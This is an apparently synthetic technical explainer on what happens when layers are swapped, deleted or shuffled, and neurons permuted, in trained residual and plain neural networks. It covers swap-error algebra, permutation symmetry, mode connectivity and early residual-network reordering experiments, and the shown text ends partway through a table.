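# Swapping layers and permuting neurons in trained neural networks: what survives, what breaks, and what this shows about where information sits

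## What it means to swap layers, and why a skip connection changes the result

In a layer swap, an experimenter exchanges the positions of two layers in a trained neural network, leaves their parameters unchanged, and compares the network's output with the original's. Related experiments delete a layer, overwrite it with a copy of another, run many layers in a random order, or renumber the neurons inside one layer. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) reported that a deep image classifier tolerates considerable reordering of its layers, and others have since repeated the test on language models. The results help show how computation is divided among the parts of a trained network, in particular how much the output depends on any one part and on the order in which the parts run.

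### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

An artificial neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with the input.

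A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side on the same input. Their activations form a list of numbers, or vector, that goes on to the next layer. In deep networks, "layer" usually means a larger unit, also called a block, that contains several such steps and repeats many times with the same design but different weights. From here on, "layer" means this larger unit. Layers can be swapped because their design repeats. If every layer takes in and gives out a vector of the same length, the network can still run with any layer in any position. Layers with different input and output lengths can't be swapped this way, so when Veit and colleagues reordered their networks, they left out the few blocks that shrink the image.

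In a plain network each layer works only on the output of the layer before it. With three layers and an input x, the output is

f₃(f₂(f₁(x))).

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + f(x) instead of f(x). The term f(x) is the layer's update. In a network with skip connections, called a residual network, the vector at any depth is the sum of the original input and all the updates so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. It describes each layer as "reading" from the stream by applying a linear map to it and "writing" by adding a vector, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

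Most language models are transformers, a kind of residual network. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, writes the usual layer as two additions:

x′ = x + attention(x), then next x = x′ + feed-forward(x′).

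After the last layer, a final map turns each token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Some details vary between models. For example, the Pythia models, an open family used in many of these experiments, run attention and the feed-forward network in parallel instead of one after the other.

Some recent models replace the plain sum. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) contrasts ordinary addition, where every update has a fixed coefficient of one, with Attention Residuals, which learns how heavily to weight each earlier output, and Hyper-Connections, which carries several residual streams in parallel. Raschka's *Attention Residuals* puts the overhead of learned weights at about 4% in training and 2% in use. Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 is built on them (Kimi, 2026). The derivation below assumes a coefficient of one and would need the weights added to cover such a model.

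### The interventions on a five-layer network

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's layers as a library of functions and represents any run through them as a list of layer numbers. The order 1-2-3-4-5 is one of many possible lists, "fixed only by training, not by necessity". This notation makes the differences between the interventions easy to see.

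| Intervention | Layers that run | Computation lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1-2-3-4-5 | none |
| Deletion of layer 3 | 1-2-4-5 | layer 3 |
| Swap of layers 3 and 4 | 1-2-4-3-5 | none |
| Reversal of the middle three | 1-4-3-2-5 | none |
| Shuffling (one random order) | 3-1-5-2-4 | none |
| Replacement of layer 3 by a copy of 4 | 1-2-4-4-5 | layer 3 |
| Layers 2, 3 and 4 in parallel | 1-(2, 3, 4)-5 | none |

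Deleting a layer from a residual network removes its update f(x) but keeps the skip connection, so x + f(x) becomes x. In a plain network, which has no skip connection, the next layer receives the output of the layer before the deleted one.

Running layers in parallel means giving them all the same input, here the output of layer 1, and then merging their outputs. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) averaged the outputs in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, which leaves the shared input at full strength but divides the sum of the layers' updates by the number of layers. Adding the updates to the input without averaging would keep their full size.

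In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) paired each swap with a matching deletion. For the swapped order 1-2-4-3-5, they also ran 1-2-4-5, which keeps layer 4 in the same early position but omits layer 3. The comparison separates the harm of running layer 3 late from the harm of not running it.

### How to measure the damage

Accuracy is the share of test items that the network gets right. It should be compared with the score from guessing, which is 10% on ten equally common classes. For this reason, Sun and colleagues rescaled their language benchmark scores so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model.

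Agreement of top predictions is the share of cases in which the altered model's most probable answer matches the intact model's. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so repeating the intact model's mistakes counts as agreement.

KL divergence compares all the output probabilities of the intact model with those of the altered model. If the intact model gives option i the probability pᵢ and the altered model gives it qᵢ, the divergence is the sum over all options of pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the probabilities of three options change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.027 and the top prediction stays the same. If they change from 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 to 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, the divergence is about 0.001, yet the top prediction changes. So a low divergence does not guarantee high agreement on the top prediction,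 especially on text where several continuations are about equally likely. Experimenters average the divergence over many prompts, which can hide a few prompts with much larger values.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts real text. It is calculated by averaging the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then raising e to that average. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Garcia measured 19.19 for GPT-2-Medium, a 24-layer OpenAI model from 2019, on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Unlike KL divergence, perplexity can improve after an intervention, because it compares the model with the text rather than with the intact model.

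Kendall's tau measures how much of the original layer order remains. It is the number of layer pairs still in their original relative order, minus the number now reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. Five layers make ten pairs. Swapping layers 3 and 4 reverses one pair and leaves nine unchanged, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The shuffle in the table scores 0.2, and a complete reversal scores −1. Swapping only the first and last layers reverses seven pairs and scores −0.4. Veit and colleagues plotted tau on the horizontal axis in their reordering experiment. Tau weights all pairs equally, so it doesn't reflect that moving the first layer may do more harm than moving the tenth.

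### Two residual layers, run in both orders

Take two layers with updates f₁ and f₂ and an input x. If layer 1 runs first, the output is

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)).

If layer 2 runs first, it is

x + f₂(x) + f₁(x + f₂(x)).

Subtract the second line from the first. The x cancels, and the remaining terms group into

[f₂(x + f₁(x)) − f₂(x)] − [f₁(x + f₂(x)) − f₁(x)].

The first bracket is the change in layer 2's update when layer 1 has already added something to the stream. The second is the same with the layers swapped. Most of each update is present in either order, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves only these two changes.

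For small updates a linear approximation gives each bracket a simpler form. Let J₂ be the Jacobian of f₂ at x, a matrix whose entries give the change in each output number per unit of small change in each input number. It records the layer's sensitivity. Then f₂(x + f₁(x)) is approximately f₂(x) + J₂·f₁(x), and the swap error becomes

J₂·f₁(x) − J₁·f₂(x).

Deleting layer 1 leaves the output x + f₂(x), which differs from the original output by f₁(x) + [f₂(x + f₁(x)) − f₂(x)], or roughly f₁(x) + J₂·f₁(x). Nothing cancels the first term, so the missing update enters the error at full size, whereas every update in the swap error is multiplied by a sensitivity.

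As a one-dimensional example, suppose layer 1 adds f₁(x) = 0.1x to its input and layer 2 adds f₂(x) = 0.05x². If the input is 1, running layer 1 first gives 1.1, and layer 2 then adds 0.05 · 1.1² = 0.0605.

| What runs | Output | Distance from the intact result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, then layer 2 | 1.1605 | 0 |
| Layer 2, then layer 1 | 1.1550 | 0.0055 |
| Both in parallel, updates added | 1.1500 | 0.0105 |
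| Layer 1 twice (layer 2 replaced) | 1.2100 | 0.0495 |
| Layer 2 twice (layer 1 replaced) | 1.1051 | 0.0554 |
| Layer 1 only (layer 2 deleted) | 1.1000 | 0.0605 |
| Layer 2 only (layer 1 deleted) | 1.0500 | 0.1105 |

Both layers have a sensitivity of 0.1 at x = 1, so the approximate formula predicts a swap error of 0.1 · 0.1 − 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.005. The remaining 0.0005 comes from the curvature of f₂, which a linear approximation ignores. Deleting a layer changes the output eleven to twenty times as much as swapping the two.

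Without the skip connections, layer 1 followed by layer 2 gives 0.05 · 0.1² = 0.0005, and the other order gives 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.005. The second result is ten times the first, whereas with the skip connections the two differed by half a percent.

It would be easy to conclude that skip connections make layers commute, meaning that the two orders give the same result. They do not. The absolute difference between the orders is 0.0055 with skip connections and 0.0045 without them. For layers that only multiply by matrices A and B it is exactly the same in both cases, (BA − AB)x. The skip connections contribute a large common part, x plus the two updates, that is there in either order, and the order-dependent part is small beside it. A plain network has no common part: its whole output consists of one layer applied to the other's result. (The exact factor of ten is an accident of the slope 0.1 in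 f₁; a slope of 1 would have made the two plain orders agree.)

### When the swap error is small

The usual explanation is that residual updates are small. *I Dropped a Neural Net* (2026), which reconstructs the order of a network's shuffled blocks, estimates that the swap error is on the order of the product of the two updates' sizes. The derivation depends on sensitivity, so the estimate assumes that a layer with a small update also has low sensitivity. This is often true, but the function 0.01 · sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01 even though its slope, which measures its sensitivity, reaches 10.

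An update can be smaller relative to the stream in later layers. Most current transformers rescale the stream to a standard size before each step (pre-normalisation) and add the step's result to the unscaled stream. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the stream then tends to grow with depth, and any one layer's share of it shrinks. A late layer's rescaled input therefore changes less when a neighbour's update of a given size is missing or arrives early. However, Lad and colleagues found that feed-forward outputs also grow with depth and peak in the last layers in all eleven models they measured, so a layer's share may not keep shrinking through the last layers.

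Garcia estimated the sensitivities directly, as the largest factor by which a layer's update can magnify a small change in its input. In GPT-2-Medium, with layers numbered from 0, the average was 17.7 for the first layer, between 1.1 and 1.5 for layers 4 to 11, 0.75 for layer 20 and 2.2 for the last. In Pythia-410M, which also has 24 layers, it fell from 15.0 at the first layer to about 1.05 at layer 12, then rose to 12.3 at the last. These numbers fit the idea that the ends of a network are delicate, but not that the middle is safe because its sensitivities are tiny, since in GPT-2-Medium only layer 20 stayed below 1 on every test prompt.

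These figures are worst cases, because each gives the magnification along the most sensitive direction. The swap error contains J₂·f₁(x), the response of layer 2 to the particular vector that layer 1 adds. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues note that attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention step, work on small subspaces and can easily write to ones that do not overlap. If layer 2 does not respond to the directions in which layer 1 writes, J₂·f₁(x) is zero, however large the update is and however strongly layer 2 responds to other directions.

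The two terms can also be large and cancel. Garcia describes two ways this can happen. Neighbouring layers may compute nearly the same function, so that J₁ ≈ J₂ and f₁ ≈ f₂, and the terms match. Or the layers may compute different functions whose cross-effects happen to be equal. For the second case, Garcia gives the algebra and a plausible account of some trained models but does not measure the cancellation.

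Any error that remains after the two layers then passes through later layers, which can damp or magnify it. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers*, propose measuring order sensitivity before that happens, as the size of A(B(x)) − B(A(x)) for two components A and B on a batch of inputs. In the example above, this is 0.0055. They published the definition without results. Most experiments measure at the final output instead, so their results combine the local error with the effect of later layers on it.

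### Four questions

Experiments on layers address at least four questions, and an answer to one settles little about the others.

1. Does the order of two layers matter?
2. Can one layer stand in for another?
3. Can the network do without a layer?
4. Do layers at different depths use the same representation, so that a vector from one depth is usable input at another?

Swapping, replacing and deleting layers can have different effects, as two small examples show. Suppose layer 1 adds 0.1x to its input x, and layer 2 adds 0.3x. Starting from 1, the output is 1.43 in either order. Replacing layer 2 with a copy of layer 1 lowers the output to 1.21, and deleting layer 2 lowers it to 1.1. So the layers can be swapped, but neither can replace the other or be deleted without changing the output. If both layers instead add 0.1x, swapping them or replacing one with a copy of the other changes nothing,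 but deleting one still lowers the output from 1.21 to 1.1.

Garcia uses separate names for the properties behind the first three questions (commutativity, substitutability and marginal contribution) and finds that in some language models the tests for order and for substitution disagree several-fold. Garcia nonetheless argues from the first question to the third: if two layers nearly commute, then each one's update hardly depends on the other's, the pair's output is close to x + f₁(x) + f₂(x), and removing the weaker layer does limited harm. Garcia offers this as a heuristic to check by experiment, not a guarantee. The first step does not hold mathematically. Layers with updates 0.1x and 0.3x commute exactly, yet running either one first increases the other's update by 0.03x. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) derives the general result for an attention step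 and a feed-forward step, showing that the error from reversing them depends on the difference between the two cross-terms, while the error from running them in parallel depends on only one cross-term. A pair can therefore give the same output in either order but a different output when run in parallel.

The question about representation is harder to test, because no single intervention isolates it. Sun and colleagues compare the layers to painters on an assembly line. Each painter receives the canvas, adds a few strokes or none, and passes it on. Painters who share a vocabulary can trade places without ruining the picture, even if some of the background ends up on top of the foreground. On this view, tolerance of swaps is evidence that the layers share a representation. This evidence is weak on its own, because a layer that adds almost nothing can be moved without much harm even if it can't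 interpret its new input. The matched deletion of Lad and colleagues helps rule out that explanation. If running a layer in the wrong place does less harm than leaving it out, the layer must still be contributing something useful from its unfamiliar input.

Sun and colleagues also measure the angle between vectors at different depths. In a residual network, neighbouring depths share most of their running sum, so their vectors will point in similar directions even if the layers that follow respond to quite different features. Sun and colleagues therefore treat high similarity as suggestive and put more weight on its agreement with the skipping and switching results.

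## Permuting neurons: an exact symmetry, and what happens when it is broken

Neurons within a layer can also be swapped, and this provably leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer still multiplies each activation by its own weight. The next layer adds up these products, and their order doesn't affect the sum, so a neuron's position in its layer is only a label.

### Renumbering two neurons

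Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, h₁ = relu(x) and h₂ = relu(−x), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 3h₁ − 2h₂. At x = 2 the hidden values are 2 and 0, so the output is 6.

| Version | Hidden values at x = 2 | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 0 | 3, −2 | 6 |
| Matched renumbering | 0, 2 | −2, 3 | 6 |
| Unmatched exchange | 0, 2 | 3, −2 | −4 |

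Unlike a matched renumbering, an unmatched exchange moves the hidden values without their output weights. This gives the output the wrong sign for every nonzero input, not just x = 2. The original network computes 3x for positive inputs and 2x for negative ones, while the mismatched network computes −2x and −3x.

For the general case, let W₁ and b₁ be the hidden layer's weights and biases (constants added before the nonlinear step), W₂ the next layer's weights, and σ the nonlinear function. A permutation matrix P reorders a list, and its transpose Pᵀ restores the old order, so PᵀP is the identity. Replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. The output becomes

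W₂Pᵀ·σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂PᵀP·σ(W₁x + b₁) = W₂·σ(W₁x + b₁).

P can move outside σ because σ acts on each number separately. If the network also has a step that doesn't, such as a normalisation that groups neurons by index, some renumberings can change its output.

A hidden layer of n neurons has n! orderings, so it has n! equivalent forms (fewer if some neurons are exact copies). *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a small network with three layers of 512 neurons and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier.

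The symmetry doesn't depend on training. A network with random weights has just as many equivalent forms, so the symmetry is not evidence that a trained network has learned spare copies of anything. Neither neuron in the example is spare. Without h₂, for instance, the output would be 0 instead of 2x for every negative input.

### What an unmatched exchange measures

Suppose neurons i and j feed one output through the weights wᵢ and wⱼ. Exchanging their activations, and nothing else, changes the output by

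(wᵢ − wⱼ)(hⱼ − hᵢ).

In the example, the change is (3 + 2)(0 − 2) = −10. It is zero only if the two neurons have equal activations, as when both are inactive, or equal output weights. The effect of an unmatched exchange therefore depends on what the network has learned.

Kumar and Najan (2026) made such exchanges on purpose in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* Language models can predict a small network's output from its weights alone, and the researchers wanted to know whether a model does this by working through the computation or by recognising statistical regularities in the weights. They reordered the columns of the network's final weight matrix and left everything else in place. This preserves the matrix's entries, norms and singular values, so each layer's statistics look the same although the function has changed.

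They began with 24 networks, each with four inputs, eight hidden neurons and three classes. The permutation changed the predicted class on a median of 86.9% of 10,000 random inputs. They had selected permutations that altered the function, so a typical one may do less damage, but harmless ones were rare. Of the 64 random permutations they tried per network in which every column moved, none left all 16 test predictions unchanged.

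In one experiment, a single pair of columns was swapped in each of 60 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy changed by at least half a percentage point in 49 of the networks, and the median number of changed predictions was 1,478 out of 10,000 test images. In eight networks, no prediction changed. A matched renumbering of the same neurons reproduced the original outputs to within 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

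Kumar and Najan also built networks by hand in which each hidden neuron contributes mainly to one class's score. In these networks, a median of 23% of all pair exchanges left every test prediction unchanged. Exchanges between neurons that contributed mainly to the same class were often harmless, but the median harmless share was zero for pairs that contributed mainly to different classes. The formula predicts this pattern, since two neurons that contribute mainly to the same class have similar output weights.

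### Restoring a lost order

*Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a network's owner can restore the order of its neurons after someone has permuted them. The problem comes from watermarking, in which the owner hides a signature in the weights. If someone permutes the neurons in a layer and reorders the next layer's weights to match, the network behaves as before, but a check that reads the weights in their stored order no longer finds the signature.

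Redundant neurons complicate the task. In VGG-16, an image classifier without skip connections, the researchers found two neurons whose outputs had a cosine similarity of 1, so they were exactly proportional, while their weights had a similarity of −0.02, about what unrelated weights would give. The two neurons' sums were less alike before the nonlinear step, which hid the difference. If the outputs were equal rather than just proportional, an unmatched exchange of these neurons would have no effect on the images tested, though the neurons might well respond differently to other images.

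Such look-alikes make it unreliable to identify neurons by their responses. The researchers trained an artificial input to spread the neurons' outputs as far apart as possible, but after 1% of additional training it identified only 10% of the neurons. Ranking neurons by the size of their weights was also unreliable, since some sizes differed by only about 10⁻⁵ and rounding the weights changed the ranking. Learning a separate input for each neuron worked, but the set of inputs took more storage than the network itself.

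The method they settled on pairs each neuron of the permuted network with the neuron of the original whose incoming weights have the highest cosine similarity, so it needs a copy of the original. They tested it on the second-to-last layer of nine architectures. After further training, for up to a tenth of the original training time, it put every neuron back in its original position in all nine. It also restored the full order in VGG-16 after they rounded the weights to two bits, even though the rounding raised the error to 88%, close to guessing. It was less reliable after severe pruning. With 99% of the layer's weights set to zero, it placed 99.9% of neurons correctly in VGG-16, 81% in ResNet50 and 26% in a small object detector.

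These results show that neurons can have redundant outputs on the data tested and still be easy to tell apart by their weights.

### Aligning separately trained networks

Two training runs that start from different random weights usually produce networks that perform about equally well but have very different weights. Some of that difference is only in how the neurons are numbered, but the numbering matters when the weights are averaged. The two-neuron network above and its renumbered copy compute the same function, but their incoming weights, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), average to (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Restoring the copy's original numbering before averaging gives the original network.

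Researchers measure this with the loss barrier. They mix the weights of networks A and B in every proportion, find the mixture with the highest loss (the error score that training minimises), and subtract the average loss of A and B. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, have this property once their neurons are suitably renumbered.

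Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture with three ways of finding the renumbering:

- Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs the neurons whose activations agree best. This is a linear assignment problem, like giving n workers n jobs at the lowest total cost, and fast exact algorithms exist for it.
- Weight matching needs no data. It pairs neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights. Reordering one layer also reorders the inputs of the next, which ties the layers together and makes the full problem NP-hard. The algorithm therefore holds all layers but one fixed, solves that one, and cycles through the network until nothing improves.
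- A third method trains the permutation itself to lower the loss of the averaged network. It gave the best results and was by far the slowest.

All three methods removed the barrier between small networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed the barrier between two residual networks for the first time, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs, matching lowered the barrier between two ResNet50 models by 67%. The merged model classified 51% of images correctly, compared with 1.4% for a model merged using an earlier matching method.

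Ainsworth and colleagues also report that their methods fail on narrow networks, on networks early in training, with some unsuitable learning rates, and on ConvNeXt, an image architecture with few permutation symmetries. These failures don't refute the conjecture, because nobody can try all the permutations. The researchers did construct one pair of networks that no permutation can connect. Both networks perfectly classify points by whether x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Network A tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and network B does the reverse. A barrier remains between them under all four possible permutations, because a permutation moves neurons only within a layer. The researchers chose the weights by hand, so the pair does not contradict a conjecture about trained networks. It does show that permuting neurons cannot compensate for doing the same steps in a different order.

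The early evidence also fell short of showing that networks share a single solution. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence concerned pairs of networks. Having a permutation that aligns any two networks doesn't give one that aligns a network with all the others at once. For networks without nonlinear steps, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that permutations connect otherwise separate sets of perfect solutions, though the connecting paths need not be straight.

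Later work makes a low barrier harder to interpret. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that independently trained networks, if wide enough, can be averaged without permutation and keep about their original accuracy. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, attribute this to a lack of interference. When networks A and B are very wide, A's weights produce almost no output from B's activations, and vice versa. The averaged network therefore runs both computations side by side, with the signal from each halved at every layer. After rescaling, its output resembles the combined predictions of the two separate models.

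Ito and colleagues then searched for permutations that reduce interference instead of increasing similarity. This let them merge a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, a task on which weight matching does poorly. So two networks with a low barrier between them may contain different neurons that interfere little with each other, rather than the same neurons in a different order.

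### The residual stream has one numbering for all layers

In a transformer, the hidden neurons of each feed-forward network are used only within their layer, so the algebra above applies to them unchanged. The attention heads of a layer can also go in any order, because the layer adds up their outputs. All layers share the residual stream, so its dimensions can't be reordered in one layer alone.

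If one layer writes its update in a new order, as Pf(x), while the skip connection still carries x in the old order, the sum is x + Pf(x). The next layer cannot correct this by reordering its input, because applying Pᵀ gives Pᵀx + f(x), which restores the order of the update but scrambles x. For example, suppose a layer in a two-number stream adds the relu of the first number to the second, so that (2, 5) becomes (2, 7). If that layer alone writes its update in reverse order, the result is (4, 5), and neither ordering of 4 and 5 gives 2 and 7.

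Renumbering the stream therefore requires changes to every part of the model that uses it: the initial vectors for the tokens, the input and output weights of every layer, the normalisation parameters and the final map to probabilities. Xu, Xiang and colleagues, in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, proved in 2024 that this renumbering is exact for standard transformers. They replace each square weight matrix W in the layers with P⁻¹WP, using the same permutation matrix P throughout, and adjust the remaining parameters to match. The result also holds during training, because the gradients (the directions in which training changes the weights) are permuted in the same way. They also proved that if the model has already added position information, reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs.

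In their experiments, a permuted GPT-2 with the correct reordering at the entrance and exit had a perplexity of 48.55, the same as the original. When they fed the permuted layers ordinary inputs, perplexity rose to the order of 10⁷, about that of a model with random weights. Accuracy also fell to about chance in an image transformer (10% on ten classes) and in BERT, a model for classifying text (50% on two). The permuted layers still matched one another perfectly, so the failure came only from their mismatch with the parts before and after them. Further training repaired some of the damage, bringing GPT-2 to 86.2% on film reviews in the mismatched numbering, against 93.7% with the permutation handled correctly.

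The shared numbering also shapes the problem of aligning two transformers. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, fit a separate permutation for each layer's hidden neurons and another for its heads, but only one matrix for the whole stream. That matrix can be any rotation or reflection. RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, divides a vector by its overall size, which a rotation leaves unchanged, and the researchers rewrite the older LayerNorm in terms of it. They trained pairs of small image transformers and a pair of six-layer GPT-2-style language models from scratch, and measured these loss barriers:

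| Alignment | Images, 10 classes | Images, 100 classes | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, stream permuted only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching starts from the weight-matching solution and trains the alignment to lower the loss of the mixed models. Training barely changed the permutations of neurons and heads. Nearly all of the adjustment was to the single matrix that aligns the residual stream, so in these models the simpler methods' errors were mainly in aligning the coordinates that the layers share.

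It is doubtful that this carries over to larger models. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) worked out which transformations leave attention unchanged and built a matching method on them. Barriers were reliably low when they reset and retrained only the first attention layer, but when they retrained entire models, they found low barriers only on small datasets. They found no low barriers on ImageNet or three large text collections, despite searching extensively over head orders and random seeds. As with earlier failures, a better alignment may exist, and the researchers note that no general method can certify that a given alignment is the best. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to models whose layers contain several alternative feed-forward networks.

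Tran and colleagues also found that the symmetry depends on the position encoding. In basic attention, multiplying a head's query weights by any invertible matrix and its key weights by the inverse leaves the output unchanged, because the two matrices cancel. Rotary encodings, which most recent language models use, rotate queries relative to keys by an amount that depends on the distance between tokens. Only matrices that commute with those rotations still cancel, which leaves far fewer equivalent sets of weights.

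### Why a layer swap needs shared coordinates

In a plain network, each boundary between two layers has its own neuron numbering, so the result of a layer swap is partly arbitrary. For example, suppose layer A doubles the first of two positive numbers and layer B triples the second. Starting from (1, 1), either order gives (2, 3), so the swap is harmless.

Suppose the neurons at the boundary between A and B are renumbered. Layer A′ does what A does and then exchanges the two numbers. Layer B′ exchanges them back and then does what B does. The two exchanges cancel, so running A′ and then B′ still turns (1, 1) into (2, 3), and the network as a whole computes the same function. But if B′ runs first, it turns (1, 1) into (1, 3), and A′ turns that into (3, 2). The network now fails the swap test, although only the numbering of its neurons has changed.

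Training does not prevent this. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) that the usual random starting weights favour no ordering of the hidden neurons and that gradient-based training treats all orderings alike. At a boundary with n neurons, all n! numberings are therefore equally likely. With 512 neurons, the chance that two successive boundaries have matching numberings is negligible. Swapping layers in a plain network thus adds the harm of an unmatched permutation to any harm from the change of order, and the results above suggest how large that added harm can be.

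A skip connection removes this freedom. It adds coordinate i of a layer's input to coordinate i of its output, so both must be numbered the same way. The stream can then be renumbered only in all layers at once. Such a renumbering turns the swapped network into an equivalent one, so the measured damage is the same whichever equivalent form training produced.

Bürgin and colleagues note that formally breaking a permutation symmetry does not guarantee that a given neuron will take the same role in every training run. If the inputs vary in only a few directions, two neurons with different constraints may still be able to compute the same functions on them, although one may need larger weights.

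The architecture gives layers shared coordinates before any training, which makes a successful swap possible but does not guarantee it. The coordinates stay the same when a layer moves, but the harm from the new order still depends on the sensitivities in the swap-error formula, which training determines.

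## Residual image networks: the first deletion and reordering experiments

Researchers deleted layers from trained networks before they tried reordering them. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, built highway networks, a forerunner of residual networks in which each layer computes

T(x)·H(x) + (1 − T(x))·x.

H(x) is the layer's new output, and T(x) is a learned gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the new output replaces the input. Setting all of a layer's gates to 0 effectively deletes the layer, because it then only copies its input. The researchers did this to one layer at a time in two 50-layer networks of the same design. In the network trained on handwritten digits, removing any one of layers 15 to 45 had almost no effect on the error. In the network trained on a harder task, classifying the small photographs of CIFAR-100 into 100 classes,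 removing any one of the first 40 or so layers did noticeable harm.

A year later Veit and colleagues repeated the deletion test on residual networks and added the reordering test. Their main network was a 110-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. It has 54 repeated units, or blocks, each containing two convolutions (layers that apply one small set of weights at every position in the image). The researchers also tested a 200-layer network with 66 blocks on ImageNet and, for comparison, a 15-layer VGG network without skip connections. They gave every VGG layer 128 channels so that removing one wouldn't cause a size mismatch. They trained the networks in the standard way, without preparing them for missing or misplaced blocks.

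The 54 blocks form three stages of 18. Within a stage, all blocks have inputs and outputs of the same size. From one stage to the next, downsampling blocks shrink the image from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 to 8 × 8 positions and double the number of channels each time. Their skip path needs a projection, a step with its own weights, because their input and output differ in size.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

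Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting a block from the residual network usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, whose removal reduced accuracy modestly on CIFAR-10 and more on ImageNet. For these blocks, the researchers removed only the update and kept the projection, which still changed the size. The VGG network was also shallower, so each deletion removed a much larger share of it (one of 15 layers, compared with one of 54 blocks). The comparison therefore can't show that skip connections account for the whole difference.

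Some networks with skip connections do fail after a single deletion. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) trained a ten-block network that keeps the image at full size throughout and so has no projections. Dropping the first block was catastrophic, but dropping most of the later ones had little effect. The early blocks, especially the first, changed the stream far more than the rest, with updates up to twice the size of their input. A longer network that shrinks the image by averaging neighbouring positions had the same weakness. The 110-layer design did not, which the researchers attribute to its projections making much of the change to the representation that the first blocks would otherwise have to make.

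As Veit and colleagues deleted more randomly chosen blocks from their network, its error rose gradually. The error was 6.1% for the intact network and about 20% with ten blocks deleted. With twenty deleted, performance dropped severely.

In the reordering test, Veit and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks with matching sizes and plotted the error against Kendall's tau. The error again rose smoothly as the order moved further from the original. The swaps put high-level transformations before low-level ones, and the researchers were surprised that a trained network still worked after this much rearrangement.

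The swaps were less drastic than they may sound. Veit and colleagues left out the downsampling blocks, and *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) notes that the need for matching sizes confines every swap to one stage. As a result, at most 425 of the 1,431 pairs formed by the 54 blocks can change their relative order. Even if every stage ran completely backwards, Kendall's tau for the whole network would be about 0.41, compared with −1 for a full reversal. Skip connections do not protect a network from every rearrangement. *LayerShuffle* (2024) reports that ordinary vision transformers, which also have skip connections, fell from over 80% accuracy on ImageNet to about 0.1%, the level of guessing, when all their layers ran in arbitrary order.

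### The eight paths through three blocks

Veit and colleagues explained their results by rewriting the network. With three residual blocks and an input x, substituting each block's output into the next gives

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)) + f₃(x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))).

If the updates are linear, the brackets multiply out into eight terms. Each term corresponds to a path from input to output that goes through some blocks and skips the others. For example, suppose the input is 1 and the three blocks add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 times their input.

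| Blocks on the path | Paths | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 |
| 1 | f₁, f₂, f₃ | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
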